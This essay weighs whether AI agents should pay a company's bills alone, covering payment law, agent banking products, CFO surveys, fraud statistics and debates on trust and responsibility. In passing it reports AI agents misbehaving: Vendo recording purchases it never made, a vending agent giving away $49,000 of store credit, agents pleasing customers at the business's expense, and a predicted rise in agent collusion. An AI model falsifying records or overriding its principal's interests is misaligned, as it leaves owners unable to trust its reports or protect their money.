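# Should an AI have the final say over a company's money? Delegation, accountability and human oversight

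## What it means to have the final say over a company's money

An AI agent is an AI model that can take actions as well as write text, using tools such as an email account or a bank account. In 2026, several financial firms began selling business accounts and payment cards for these agents. A company can now let an agent read a supplier's invoice, judge that it is due and pay it without anyone at the company seeing the payment first. Some people would let a capable agent decide alone, some want a person to sign every payment, and others would let the agent decide within limits that people set.

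Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, distinguishes an agent from a plain language model by the system around the model, which lets the agent break a goal into tasks, use outside tools and data, track its progress between steps and revise its plan. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, classifies software as a financial actor by whether it can create or discharge obligations. A simple script that can move money out of a wallet may therefore qualify, while a highly autonomous customer-service bot that cannot commit its company to anything does not. Gong reasons that a payment instruction changes who owes what to whom, whereas a mistaken analysis transfers nothing by itself.

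### One payment, from invoice to bank statement

A hypothetical firm has 12 employees and $180,000 in cash. It makes 150 supplier payments a month, or about seven every working day, and most are under $1,000. A packaging supplier emails the firm an invoice for $840.

The payment begins as a request. An employee or an agent checks that the firm ordered the boxes, that they arrived and that the price matches the order, then enters the bill with the supplier's bank details. Next comes approval, when someone with the authority to commit the firm's money agrees to pay this amount to this payee. Release is the instruction to the bank, or the entry of a card number at a checkout. The last step is reconciliation, in which a bookkeeper compares the company's records with the bank's, after the money has left, to find missing, wrong or unexpected payments.

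The firm commits itself at two points in this sequence. It became liable for the $840 when it ordered the boxes, before any invoice existed, so an agent that may place orders can commit the firm's money even if it has no access to the bank account. The cash is committed later, when the bank accepts the payment instruction. American states regulate this through Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on transfers between banks. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *810 ILCS 5/4A-211*, the sender can cancel a payment order if the bank receives notice in time to act before accepting the order. After acceptance, a cancellation has no effect unless the bank agrees or a rule of the transfer system allows it. Under the same provision in New York, the New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order*, a cancellation must also pass any security procedure the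 firm and its bank use, unless the bank waives that requirement, so a phone call from a worried owner might not be enough to stop a payment.

### Final say, sign-off and limits

The final say is the power to commit money without needing anyone else's agreement. In the packaging example, it belongs to whoever approves the invoice, and the person who presses "send" afterwards may have no discretion. If an agent both approves and releases the payment, the agent has the final say. Notifying the owner a second later does not change that, because the bank already has the order.

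Sign-off is a person's approval of a specific transaction before it takes effect. Limits are restrictions on amount, payee, purpose or time that the payment system enforces and the agent cannot change. An instruction telling the agent to stay under $500 is not a limit in this sense, because nothing outside the agent enforces it. Kenneth Paqvalén, finance chief of the software company Aptitude, makes the same point in The Daily Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority*, saying that controls belong in the accounting process, "not left to a prompt". Within enforced limits, the agent has the final say over each payment, because the owner has decided about a class of payments in advance and given up deciding about each one.

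Segregation of duties, a rule much older than AI, means that no one person or system may request, approve, pay and record the same transaction. An employee who can invent a supplier, approve its invoice and pay it can steal from the company, and one who also keeps the books can hide the theft. According to *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026), an article from the payments-industry news service PYMNTS, a company that gives one AI access to its email, purchasing, accounting and payment systems can end up with a single identity holding the powers these controls are meant to separate. Irina Berkon, finance chief of the blockchain company Metallicus, told The Daily Upside that permission to prepare or initiate a payment should not automatically include authority to approve and execute it. Berkon also doubts that a second agent is an independent check on the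 first if the two share permissions or weaknesses.

Small firms had trouble following this rule even before AI agents. In a firm with 12 employees, the owner may well request, approve and pay the same bill, and the only other person who checks it may be an outside bookkeeper who sees it weeks later.

### Four levels of authority

Han distinguishes four levels of authority: assist, recommend, act with approval, and act autonomously. The $840 invoice can illustrate all of them.

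- **Assist.** The agent finds the invoice in the inbox, matches it to the order and puts both in front of the bookkeeper.
- **Recommend.** The agent also advises paying on the 28th, because a large customer's payment should arrive on the 27th.
- **Act with approval.** The agent fills in the transfer, and the bank receives it only when the owner presses "approve".
- **Act alone.** The agent pays the invoice, and the owner finds out from the bank statement.

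The model may be identical in each case, but in Han's account, the more authority it has, the more evidence the company must keep so that it can later explain and reconstruct the decision. In Han's example, an agent that summarises a loan applicant's file leaves the decision to a human reviewer, but if the lender authorises the same agent to refuse the loan, the lender must be able to show an examiner months later how the refusal came about. Supplier payments rarely attract that kind of scrutiny, though an auditor or a tax inspector may still ask why the firm paid a particular bill.

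An AI agent gains the final say when it moves from "act with approval" to "act alone". In practice, the boundary between these levels can be unclear. An owner who approves forty payments with one tap has formally decided on each of them, however much attention each one got. The level can also vary by task. A firm might let its agent pay the phone bill alone but only make recommendations about a loan.

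### Kinds of financial decision

How much authority an agent should have depends mainly on how much money is at stake in a decision, how easily someone else can check it, and how easily the firm can reverse it. For the invented firm, these three properties look roughly like this.

| Decision | Size | Ease of checking | Ease of reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine bills | Mostly under $1,000 | High: compare the bill with the order and the delivery | Fair: a regular supplier can refund an overpayment or credit it to the next invoice |
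| Pricing and purchasing | Small per item, large in total | Mixed: quotes are visible, but a bad price shows up only in later sales | Mixed: the firm can change a price tomorrow, but completed sales stand and unwanted stock may stay |
| Cash management (when to pay, how much to keep available) | Up to the whole $180,000 | Mixed: balances are plain, forecasts are not | High between the firm's own accounts; low once it has missed a payroll |
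| Borrowing | Often tens of thousands of dollars, over years | Mixed: the terms are plain, the need for the loan is a judgement | Low: early repayment may cost money, and guarantees bind |
| Strategic spending (a lease, a new product, an acquisition) | Can exceed the firm's cash | Low: results may take years | Low |

Routine bills are the easiest case in every respect. A duplicate payment of $840 costs the firm less than half a percent of its cash, and a bookkeeper who has the order can spot it in a minute. Pricing is riskier than the small sums suggest, because an agent that sets a price slightly too low repeats the error with every sale and no single transaction looks wrong. Cash management involves the firm's largest amounts, but a transfer from its current account to its savings account is trivial to reverse, so the risk depends on whether the agent can send money outside the firm. The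 owner or the board usually decides on borrowing and strategic spending, where directors' legal duties also apply.

### Getting money back

The payment method also affects how reversible a decision is. Disputing a card transaction is the most familiar way for a payer to seek a reversal. Mercury, an American business-banking company that issues cards for AI agents, tells customers in its help page *Agent cards* that they can dispute an agent's purchases through the same process as any other card transaction. It also says they are responsible for how their agent uses the card, just as they would be for an employee's purchases. A dispute may fail, and the firm has little basis for one if the agent bought the wrong software from an honest merchant who delivered it.

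Ordinary American bank transfers mostly run through a network called ACH, whose rules come from an association called Nacha. The sender can reverse an ACH payment only for listed errors, such as a duplicate, a wrong recipient or a wrong amount, and the reversal must reach the recipient's bank within five banking days of settlement. Grasshopper Bank's *ACH Reversals* also lists certain payments made on the wrong date. According to Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024), the recipient's bank has no obligation to process even a valid reversal and may return it if the recipient's account lacks the funds. For other cases, Nacha's *Risk Management Topics* describes a rule that lets the sender's bank ask for the money back for any reason. The recipient's bank must respond within ten banking days but may refuse.

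These rules cover clerical errors much better than errors of judgement. If an agent pays the packaging company twice, the firm has a standard remedy. If the agent decides that a worthless service is worth $900 and pays the right seller the right amount, no listed error has occurred. Small companies also often reconcile their accounts only once a month, so they will find most duplicate payments after the five-day window has closed.

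Wires are faster and harder to recall. BankersOnline's *Reversing a Domestic Wire Transfer* (2006) applies the Article 4A rule to them, so after acceptance the sender can cancel only if the bank agrees or a system rule permits it. Stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar, give the payer even less recourse. Gong describes payment systems that already let agents buy data and online services with stablecoins. Once a blockchain has confirmed such a transfer, no bank can recall it. The payer has to ask the recipient to send the money back, although some issuers can freeze tokens at a given address.

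The invented firm is generally most likely to recover a mistaken payment to a stranger if it paid by card, followed by ACH transfer, wire and stablecoin. It could survive dozens of bad $840 card payments, but a single $45,000 wire to a fraudster would take a quarter of its cash.

### How far practice has gone

In April 2026 Meow Technologies, a financial technology company in San Francisco, launched business accounts that an AI agent can open and run. According to Meow's own announcement, *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* (Crawford, 2026), the agent can apply for the account, complete the identity checks, issue cards, send invoices and initiate transfers and wires. By default it cannot move money until the owner approves its request in a chat window or by text message. Owners can switch on permissions for wires, ACH transfers and card spending, with daily and per-transaction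 caps. The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* reported that a business with many payments can choose higher thresholds and fewer approval steps. The customer can therefore change how much of the final say the agent gets.

Company cards go further by design. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026) reported in August that Mercury's new cards let an agent make purchases without approval for each one, within limits the company sets on budget and merchants. Mercury says only a person can create one of these cards or raise its limit. By contrast, Meow's *Corporate Cards for AI Agents* (2026) says the agent can issue cards itself once the customer has turned that function on, and gives the example of a software-subscription card capped at $5,000 a month. At the invented firm, one such card would let the agent spend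 nearly 3% of the company's cash every month.

Other firms sell similar products. Bacudo's *Corpay launches Agent Card for AI business payments* (2026) reported in July that approved agents could create virtual cards through Corpay, a payments company. Sunrate's card passes higher-risk transactions to a person, according to The Paypers' *Sunrate launches Agentic Card for AI agents*. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) describes a business account that Ant International introduced in September. An agent can hold the account, which has real-time monitoring and lets the business step in.

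Finance chiefs have been more cautious than the vendors, at least at large companies. *CFO interest in agentic AI surged in Q3 but skepticism lingers* (2025) describes a 2025 survey in which the research arm of PYMNTS questioned 60 finance chiefs, all at American firms with revenue of at least $1 billion. PYMNTS reported that September that nearly 7% had agents in live use, and that none would give an agent both unrestricted access to company data and permission to execute transactions.

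A second survey, from 23 to 31 October 2025, again covered 60 finance chiefs at American firms of that size. PYMNTS Intelligence's *CFOs Push AI Forward but Keep a Hand on the Wheel* (2025) reports that 52% of them, about 31 people, would let autonomous AI suggest changes to liquidity (the cash a firm has available) or to the timing of payments. Because the AI would only suggest these changes, people would keep the final say. Fewer than one in three finance chiefs would let it reallocate budgets. A companion report, PYMNTS Intelligence's *CFOs Are Letting AI Into the Finance Function, Carefully* (2025), found finance chiefs unwilling to let AI replace executive judgement in decisions that are irreversible or involve outside parties.

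Deloitte's *Finance Trends*, the largest and most recent of these surveys of attitudes, covered 1,434 finance leaders in 26 countries in spring 2026, again at companies with revenue of $1 billion or more. Of these leaders, 77% were comfortable with agents making some decisions autonomously, and 14% with fully autonomous agents for more critical decisions. The questions differ too much from the 2025 ones for the results to show a trend. The gap between 77% and 14% suggests that many finance leaders already sort decisions by how much a mistake would cost.

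Companies can use AI to manage money without giving it authority over spending. In October 2026 PYMNTS Intelligence's *Time to Cash*, a survey of 100 American finance chiefs, found that 94% of companies used at least one AI tool for cash flow, up from 70% a year earlier. Yet Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that business use of AI still follows the working week. Among customers of Ramp, a corporate card company, Sunday's share of weekly AI use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's 6.5% share of card transactions. Stevens takes this as a sign that employees still start and supervise most of the work. The data measure AI use in general and do not show how many payments agents make, since an agent that paid invoices only on banking days would produce the same weekly pattern.

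There is little evidence about smaller companies. *Agentic AI is handling more finance work*, in the Journal of Accountancy, reports a survey of 100 finance chiefs at companies with revenue between $50 million and $500 million. The survey also pointed to a continuing role for people. These companies have a finance chief, but in a 12-person firm the owner would probably have to look at 150 payments a month on top of other work.

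## The case for letting an AI decide alone

The strongest support for giving an AI the final say comes from companies that build or sell the systems. Andon Labs, an eight-person company in San Francisco, tests AI agents by having them run vending machines and shops. Its profile on the website of Y Combinator, an investor, states that "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage" (*Andon Labs*). A human in the loop is a person who must act before the system can proceed. On 14 September 2026 the company released Pion, which it calls an "agent designed to run any company fully autonomously" (quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026). Pion gives agents email, a phone, a browser and banking, and is open to users from a waiting list.

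*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Lukas Petersson, co-founder and chief executive of Andon Labs, on the agent that had run a vending machine for a year at the AI developer Anthropic: "I don't actually think humans can do much better." Petersson said full automation was zero years away for a vending-machine company, perhaps two for a company like Walmart and five for health care. Brandon Arvanaghi, chief executive of Meow, announced in FF News' *Meow Technologies Introduces Banking for AI Agents* (2026) that "Autonomous finance has arrived" and predicted that agents would soon replace banking apps and dashboards. Both executives have a commercial interest, since Andon Labs wants companies to run on Pion and Meow wants agents to open its accounts.

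Andon Labs' practice is more cautious than its slogans. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that staff could still read almost every customer conversation but could not keep up with everything the agents wrote and did, so the company had other AI models watch the agents and report problems. "Mirage" probably means that nobody can follow a busy agent closely enough to keep it safe, so the checks have to be automated. A job advertisement on Y Combinator's site fits this reading, as it predicts that by 2027 the only software AI models need will be protocols to align and control them.

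People also keep the power to intervene. The Russian-language news report *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026) says Pion's users can step in at any level, and Meow asks for the account owner's approval by default. A French article, *Andon Labs lance Pion, une plateforme permettant de gérer des entreprises*, reproduces the launch text, in which Andon Labs argues that autonomous companies would make goods and services radically cheaper. Its conditions are that a human controls the company and that the model running it is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals people intend. Andon Labs also predicts that blunders will disappear as models get smarter, but that other worrying behaviour, such as collusion, will get worse.

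For a small firm's payments, the argument is roughly that the agent should be compared with the person who would otherwise decide, who in a 12-person firm is often a busy owner with no finance staff. The agent is cheaper, works at any hour and treats the last invoice of the day like the first. Every payment that waits for the owner risks a late fee or an annoyed supplier. The agent will make mistakes, but so will the owner, and the firm can absorb the remaining losses or insure against them.

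### How small firms manage without AI

The demand for a fair comparison is reasonable, and small firms do badly in it. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, collects cases in which people steal from or cheat the organisation they work for. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Organisations with fewer than 100 employees had the highest median loss of any size group, at $126,000. A loss of that size would take 70% of the invented firm's $180,000.

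Many of these thefts went through the payment process. The table shows the share of cases that involved each of two kinds of payment fraud, and the share of victims that had each of two relevant controls at the time.

| | Fewer than 100 employees | 100 or more employees |
|---|---|---|
| Billing schemes, such as invoices from a fake supplier | 28% | 18% |
| Check and payment tampering | 18% | 8% |
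| Management review | 41% | 79% |
| Proactive monitoring of data | 17% | 58% |

These numbers cover only frauds that somebody discovered and a professional examined, so they don't measure how likely a small firm is to suffer one. The median is probably too high for small firms in general, because an owner who catches an employee taking $2,000 may never hire an investigator.

It is also unclear how many of these frauds an agent would have stopped. An agent has no debts or relatives to give it a motive for fraud, but a billing scheme starts with a false invoice, which a dishonest employee can send to an agent as easily as to an owner. The agent will catch it only by comparing the invoice with an order and a delivery record that the employee did not write. Someone also has to control the agent's settings, and that person may be a greater danger than the employee. ACFE found a median loss of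 $475,000 when owners or executives committed the fraud, against $50,000 for ordinary employees.

The benefit of an agent depends on whom it replaces. If one bookkeeper has been both approving and paying bills, handing the approvals to an agent restores some segregation of duties, which helps prevent fraud. If the owner already signs every payment, there is less employee fraud to prevent, and the agent mainly saves the owner time.

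The same fraud data give a small firm good reason to have an AI check its payments, but much weaker reason to let the AI make them. The median loss was $70,000 among victims with proactive data monitoring and $150,000 among those without it. For management review, the figures were $84,000 and $186,000. Firms with good controls may differ in other ways, so the controls may not explain the whole gap. Without any power to make payments, an AI can still compare every invoice with every order and flag a new supplier that shares an employee's address.

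ACFE counts only deliberate fraud. An agent's clearest advantage over a tired owner may be in avoiding late payments, duplicate payments and mistyped account numbers. A firm can use a year of bank and supplier statements to count the late fees it paid, the bills it paid twice and the discounts it missed. Without that baseline, the owner can't tell whether an agent with a 1% error rate would be an improvement.

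### Cheaper, always available and consistent

Suppose the owner spends three minutes on each of 150 payments a month, finding the order, checking the price and typing in the bank details. That takes seven and a half hours. If an agent does this work and the owner only reviews and approves each payment, at 30 seconds each, the total falls to 75 minutes. Giving the agent the final say saves those 75 minutes too. Most of the labour is therefore saved without giving the agent any authority to spend, although the calculation makes human approval look better than it is, since a 30-second look may not catch much.

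Running costs also depend on the job. A reporter quoted by Slashdot found that Andon Market, the company's AI-run shop in San Francisco, took in far less than it spent on the AI. An agent that only handles payments should be much cheaper, because matching 150 invoices to orders is a much smaller task than running a shop.

Consistency is harder to judge, because a language model does not get bored but also does not behave like a fixed script, and its accuracy can fall as its workload grows. Before a conference in June 2026, Andon Labs had an agent named Vendo buy supplies for the attendees while about 25 journalists at Fortune sent it requests. Lichtenberg reports that Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and then ordered everything the night before, though the goods arrived in time. Petersson's explanation was that the agent is very good with a single task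 but "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred in parallel.

For a finance department, the false records are more serious than the late orders, because an agent that marks an unpaid bill as paid corrupts the books that someone will later use to check its work. Better engineering can reduce the problem. In *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview, Andon Labs co-founder Axel Backlund described splitting the vending-machine agent into parallel branches, each following its own conversation. A firm could likewise start a fresh session for each invoice.

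### What it costs to wait

Waiting for approval can cost money. Some suppliers offer 2% off for payment within 10 days when the full amount is due in 30. On the $840 packaging bill the discount is only $16.80, but an owner who goes on holiday and misses it on 30 such bills loses $504. A delay does more damage when a web domain expires or another buyer takes the last of the stock.

Staff at Andon Labs handled refunds for its vending machines by hand, and once they did not respond for a while as customers asked for their money back. According to Andon Labs, the AI agent acting as chief executive treated the delay as a catastrophe and filled its records with alarmed, practically meaningless notes and tasks. The agent ran on a 2025 model, and newer models may react less strongly to delays. But the customers had a real complaint, and an agent with authority to refund small sums could have settled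 it at once.

Few supplier payments are this urgent. Most invoices allow weeks for payment, and an owner can approve a request by phone within minutes or hours. Avoiding that delay justifies letting an agent pay small, time-sensitive bills by itself, but it is a weak reason to let one send a $45,000 wire unsupervised, because an afternoon's delay usually does much less harm than a wrong payment of that size.

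The same records include a case where a delay helped. A customer who pretended to have a $1 million budget asked an agent to find new language-processing algorithms, and the agent drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing some. A human reviewer stopped the email before it was sent.

### When the average hides the worst case

The claim that a firm can absorb the remaining errors is the weakest part of the argument, because it relies on averages. In an invented example, the owner makes a $100 mistake in one of every 100 payments, which costs $1,800 a year over 1,800 payments. The agent makes a $100 mistake in one of every 1,000 payments, which costs $180. But each year there is also a 1% chance that the agent sends $150,000 to the wrong place and the firm never recovers it. This adds an average of $1,500 a year, bringing the agent's average yearly cost to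 $1,680.

The agent's total is $1,680, so it is the better choice on average. But in the bad year, the firm has $30,000 left and 12 people to pay. The chance of at least one such loss over ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. Choosing the lower average cost is reasonable for a corporation with thousands of accounts, but not for a firm that would close after one loss and never benefit from the savings in later years.

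One of Andon Labs' early machines produced a loss of this kind in 2025, when an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Andon Labs put the direct loss at $49,000, about three and a half times the roughly $14,000 that all seven of its machines had taken in sales. Much of this loss was probably never realized, since the agent later cancelled orders from the same promotion, but a firm cannot cancel a settled wire transfer so easily. Andon Labs concluded at the time that its agents were "clearly not ready" to manage businesses alone, though the models have improved a great deal since.

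People also cause rare, huge losses. Across organisations of all sizes, ACFE found a median loss of $104,000 per fraud case but a mean of $1,457,000, because a minority of the frauds were enormous. One case in five cost at least $1 million. The risk of ruin therefore shouldn't be held against the agent alone. One difference is speed. An agent with access to the whole balance could empty the account overnight, while a typical employee fraud ran for 12 months before anyone detected it, which gave a careful bookkeeper a dozen monthly reconciliations to notice it.

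A firm could pay a regular premium to insure against a small chance of ruin, if the policy covers payments that its own AI agent chose to make.

### One flaw, many payments

A person's mistakes tend to be scattered. An owner might mistype an account number one day and forget a bill another. But an AI agent that reads 04/05 as April 5 when the supplier means May 4 will misread every invoice from that supplier, and may make the same error in purchasing if the firm uses it there too. Such errors are correlated, meaning that one makes others more likely because they share a cause.

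The same thing can happen across firms. Take 1,000 companies, each with the 1% yearly risk of losing $150,000. If the failures are independent, about ten companies lose the money in a typical year, and an insurer that collected a little over $1,500 from each of the 1,000 could pay the $1.5 million in claims. If all 1,000 use one model and the risk comes from a flaw in it, no company loses anything in 99 years out of 100, and every company loses $150,000 in the remaining year. The average yearly loss is the same, but the insurer faces $150 million in claims at once. Real firms would fall between these cases because they differ in their settings, suppliers and payment methods. The developer can also correct a shared flaw for every company at once, whereas 1,000 bookkeepers each have to learn separately.

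Using a different model as a check may help less than it seems to. By August 2025, Andon Labs had run its agents on six language models and found all of them too eager to please customers, often at the expense of the business. The company also tried putting a second agent, prompted to care only about profit, in charge of its vending-machine agent. Backlund told Latent Space that the second agent would object to a discount, then agree to an exception after hearing about the customer's difficult situation. Petersson suspects that both were helpful assistants underneath, whatever their instructions said. Backlund added that newer models quote better prices and divide the work more sensibly. These are one company's observations, some involving customers who enjoyed tricking the machines, and they do not measure how often different models make the same mistakes on invoices. They do suggest that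 an owner who is slower and less accurate than the agent could still be a useful check, because the owner would probably make different mistakes.

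## The case for requiring a human signature

One reason to keep a person involved in payments is that an owner and an agent tend to make different mistakes. Many people who want a human signature also argue that somebody has to answer for a payment that goes wrong. This reason would hold even if the agent made fewer errors than anyone at the firm.

1. Whoever commits other people's money must be able to explain the decision, suffer a penalty if it was a bad one, and make good the loss.
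2. An AI system can do none of these things in the required sense.
3. Therefore, a person must make the final decision.

The first premise applies even to a 12-person firm whose owner holds all the shares. Much of its $180,000 will soon be due as wages, taxes and payments to suppliers, so other people lose if the money disappears. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill describes two ways that holding people to account can work. The prospect of a penalty gives them a reason to act well, and the records they must produce help outsiders judge whether they deserve trust.

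The second premise is strongest on penalties and repayment. An owner can switch an agent off, but the agent loses no wages or reputation and has no money of its own to repay anyone with. The premise is weaker on explanation, because a person can often reconstruct an agent's decision if the firm keeps a log of what the agent read and did. The agent can also give a fluent reason for any payment, but that reason may not be what led to the payment, and the agent's records may be false, as Vendo's were.

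### What executives ask for

Kenneth Paqvalén, Aptitude's finance chief, told The Daily Upside that if an AI produces a wrong number, "it's still my name on the financial statements, not the AI vendor's." Before considering anything more autonomous, Paqvalén would want a person to approve the accounting entries an AI prepares.

Executives at companies that develop AI have said similar things. Sarah Friar, finance chief of OpenAI, wrote in August 2026 that AI does not replace financial rigour or human judgement, and advised other finance chiefs to pair speed with accountability and controls (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s CFO insists AI won’t replace judgment*). A year earlier Sapna Chadha, a vice-president at Google, told a conference that agents should ask for the user's approval at key decision points. Chadha also said that nobody would want a system that could act "fully without a human in the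 loop" (Estrada, 2025, *Agentic AI systems must have ‘a human in the loop’*). These statements carry some weight because both companies would presumably sell more if customers delegated more. But a vendor also benefits when the customer has approved a decision that goes wrong.

None of these executives asks for a signature on every payment. Chadha's "key decision points" leave room for many unsupervised steps, and Paqvalén was talking about bookkeeping entries, which move no cash. Irina Berkon of Metallicus comes closest to a rule for payments, and would require human approval, or several independent authorisations, for large or unusual transactions. The executives agree that a person must remain accountable, which is a weaker requirement than having a person sign each time.

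### Trusting and relying

People often express the same worry by saying they would not trust an AI with money. Many philosophers distinguish trusting someone from merely relying on them. Annette Baier argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that to trust people is to rely on their good will towards you. Her example of mere reliance is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had overslept one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them.

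Katherine Hawley thought that commitment, not good will, distinguishes trust from reliance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives her example of a colleague who regularly brings too much lunch to work and whose leftovers you eat. You rely on the colleague, but you have no right to feel betrayed on a day without leftovers. You would have that right if the two of you had planned to share lunch. It also makes no sense to feel betrayed by a shelf that collapses under a vase, because a shelf can't make commitments.

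On one account, which treats trust as a rational prediction of behaviour, a person can trust an AI system because they can have confidence in it, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that this is only reliance. An AI system feels no good will towards its user and cannot bear responsibility for letting the user down, so the user can be disappointed by it but not betrayed. Ryan also fears that calling AI trustworthy will divert responsibility from the people who build and use it.

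Other philosophers do not rule out trust in AI. Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote in 1996 that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". *Keep Trusting* defends a notion of trust in AI that shares a core with trust between people but is distinct from it. Writing in December, Ferrario (2025) found it "somewhat disheartening" that the debate was still going on.

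The distinction matters less for company payments than it first appears to. Checking closely on someone arguably means you no longer trust them, but companies check on even honest bookkeepers every month when they reconcile the accounts. They also segregate duties so that they don't have to depend on any one employee's good will. If those controls are enough for a company to let a bookkeeper pay bills, an AI's lack of good will is not by itself a reason to refuse it the same job. The distinction matters more in a very small firm with few controls, where the owner does depend on the bookkeeper's loyalty. Replacing that bookkeeper with an AI agent would remove the loyalty without adding controls.

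On Baier's account, trusting someone with something usually means leaving them some discretion in how they look after it. Most people can tell where that discretion ends. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has overstepped, however kind the intention, even though no parent would think to forbid it. An owner who gives an AI agent discretion over payments can't safely assume that it will recognise every unwritten limit of this kind.

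*Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) advises businesses to aim for well-placed trust rather than simply more trust, which would hardly have helped the victims of the fraudster Bernie Madoff. Judging whether someone deserves trust means judging their honesty, competence and reliability in specific matters. A firm can measure an AI agent's competence and reliability by running it on last year's invoices. Honesty is harder to apply to a machine, but the firm can check whether the agent's records match the bank's. The owner can therefore test the claim that an agent can be trusted to match packaging invoices to orders, while the claim that it can be trusted with the company's money is too vague to test.

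### The responsibility gap

Even a very reliable agent will sometimes make mistakes, and someone may have to answer for them. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that for some machines there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible. In Matthias's account, people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to choose differently. With an ordinary product, the operating instructions determine who had control. For example, you are responsible if you burn your house down while using a candle properly, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects candles to explode.

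Machines that learn while they are in use break this arrangement. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, at considerable financial cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the elevator would learn, and the operator did not choose to strand anyone. Matthias calls the result a responsibility gap. A payment agent could produce a similar one. Suppose it misreads a long chain of emails that its developer never saw, and sends $45,000 to the wrong company without its owner seeing the payment. Many of today's language models do not keep learning while in use, as the elevator does, but neither the developer nor the owner can predict how one will respond to every message.

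Having a person check each decision would seem to close the responsibility gap. Matthias considers this for a system that diagnoses lung cancer and calls it "the trivial solution". Matthias objects that the system is meant for places without an expert, and that nobody would need the machine if every one came with an expert. That objection does not apply to supplier invoices. The owner of a small firm can judge an $840 bill for boxes, and the agent still saves most of the clerical work if the owner approves each payment. Anyone who favours sign-off can thus accept that the gap exists and offer the signature as a remedy. The remedy is less convincing when the agent knows more than the signer, which Matthias lists as one of the conditions that make supervision impossible. An agent that has read two years of correspondence with a supplier knows more than an owner looking at a phone.

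Ryan denies that the gap exists, because companies have always had to answer for products that behave unexpectedly, and greater autonomy does not excuse them. Ryan considers it a benefit if responsibility makes developers slower and more careful. This is a good reason to assign responsibility to developers and users, but it does not quite answer Matthias, who doubts that it would be fair to blame them.

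A better reply is that somebody chose to use the machine. Matthias allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a risky elevator without an adequate warning. By the same reasoning, an owner who knows that one payment in 1,000 goes wrong, and gives the agent access to the account anyway, has made an informed choice. Matthias objects that we cannot determine who is responsible for an elevator's failure from a statistic about how well elevators usually run. But businesses often take responsibility for risks they know only as averages. A firm that lets customers pay in 30 days expects a few never to pay, and its owner answers for that policy without knowing which ones won't.

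A loss can also be repaid without anyone being blamed for it. Matthias notes that societies spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault through means such as taxes and insurance. A firm could similarly decide in advance who will cover losses from an agent's mistakes, whether or not anyone deserves blame. The responsibility gap is therefore narrower than Matthias's argument suggests, at least for financial losses.

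### Answering for an agent as for an employee

These replies expose an unstated assumption in the argument for a signature. The two premises show at most that some person must answer for each payment. To conclude that a person must make the final decision, one has to add that whoever answers for a payment must also have approved it. Companies do not normally work that way. If an employee with a company card pays too much for packaging, the owner has to explain the overspending to a lender or a business partner, even though the owner never saw the purchase. Employers answer for thousands of acts that they did not individually approve, and an owner could answer for an AI agent in the same way. (Whether the law would treat the two alike is a separate question.)

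Defenders of sign-off reply that an owner's accountability means little without knowledge or control of the spending. When an employee makes a bad purchase, both the employee and the owner can be held to account. The employee can explain what happened and may be fired, and the fear of being fired encourages care beforehand. If an AI agent makes the purchase, only the owner can be held to account. An owner who accepts full responsibility but doesn't know why $45,000 left the account can offer an apology and perhaps some money, though there may be no money if the loss has ruined the firm.

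This reply is persuasive against an owner who gives an agent the bank login and stops checking on it, but much less so against one who tested the agent on old invoices, chose which suppliers it may pay and reads its records every Friday. That owner knows a good deal about how the agent behaves and can change or stop it, though not in time to prevent every bad payment. The argument depends on the owner having knowledge and control. Signing off on individual payments is only one way to get them, and it doesn't guarantee either.

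### When a signature only assigns blame

A signature can make accountability worse by attaching responsibility to someone who had little influence over the outcome. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame and so protect the technology's reputation.

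Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The automated system received data on the cooling water in the steam generator, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, and they shut off pumps that the reactor needed. Their mistake was serious, but they were working with false information, and the plant's managers had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters. Two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed it mainly on human error.

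The same pattern appeared with a more modern system in Arizona in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian with a safety driver at the wheel. The car's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in safety features, which would probably have stopped it in time, were off whenever Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. The driver may well have been careless, but people are bad at the job Uber had designed, which was to watch a machine that usually worked and react instantly when it did not.

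The closest example to a payment approval is a feature Tesla proposed in 2015, in which the driver would "sign off" on an automated lane change by clicking the turn signal. The click records the driver's consent but does not show whether the driver looked at the next lane.

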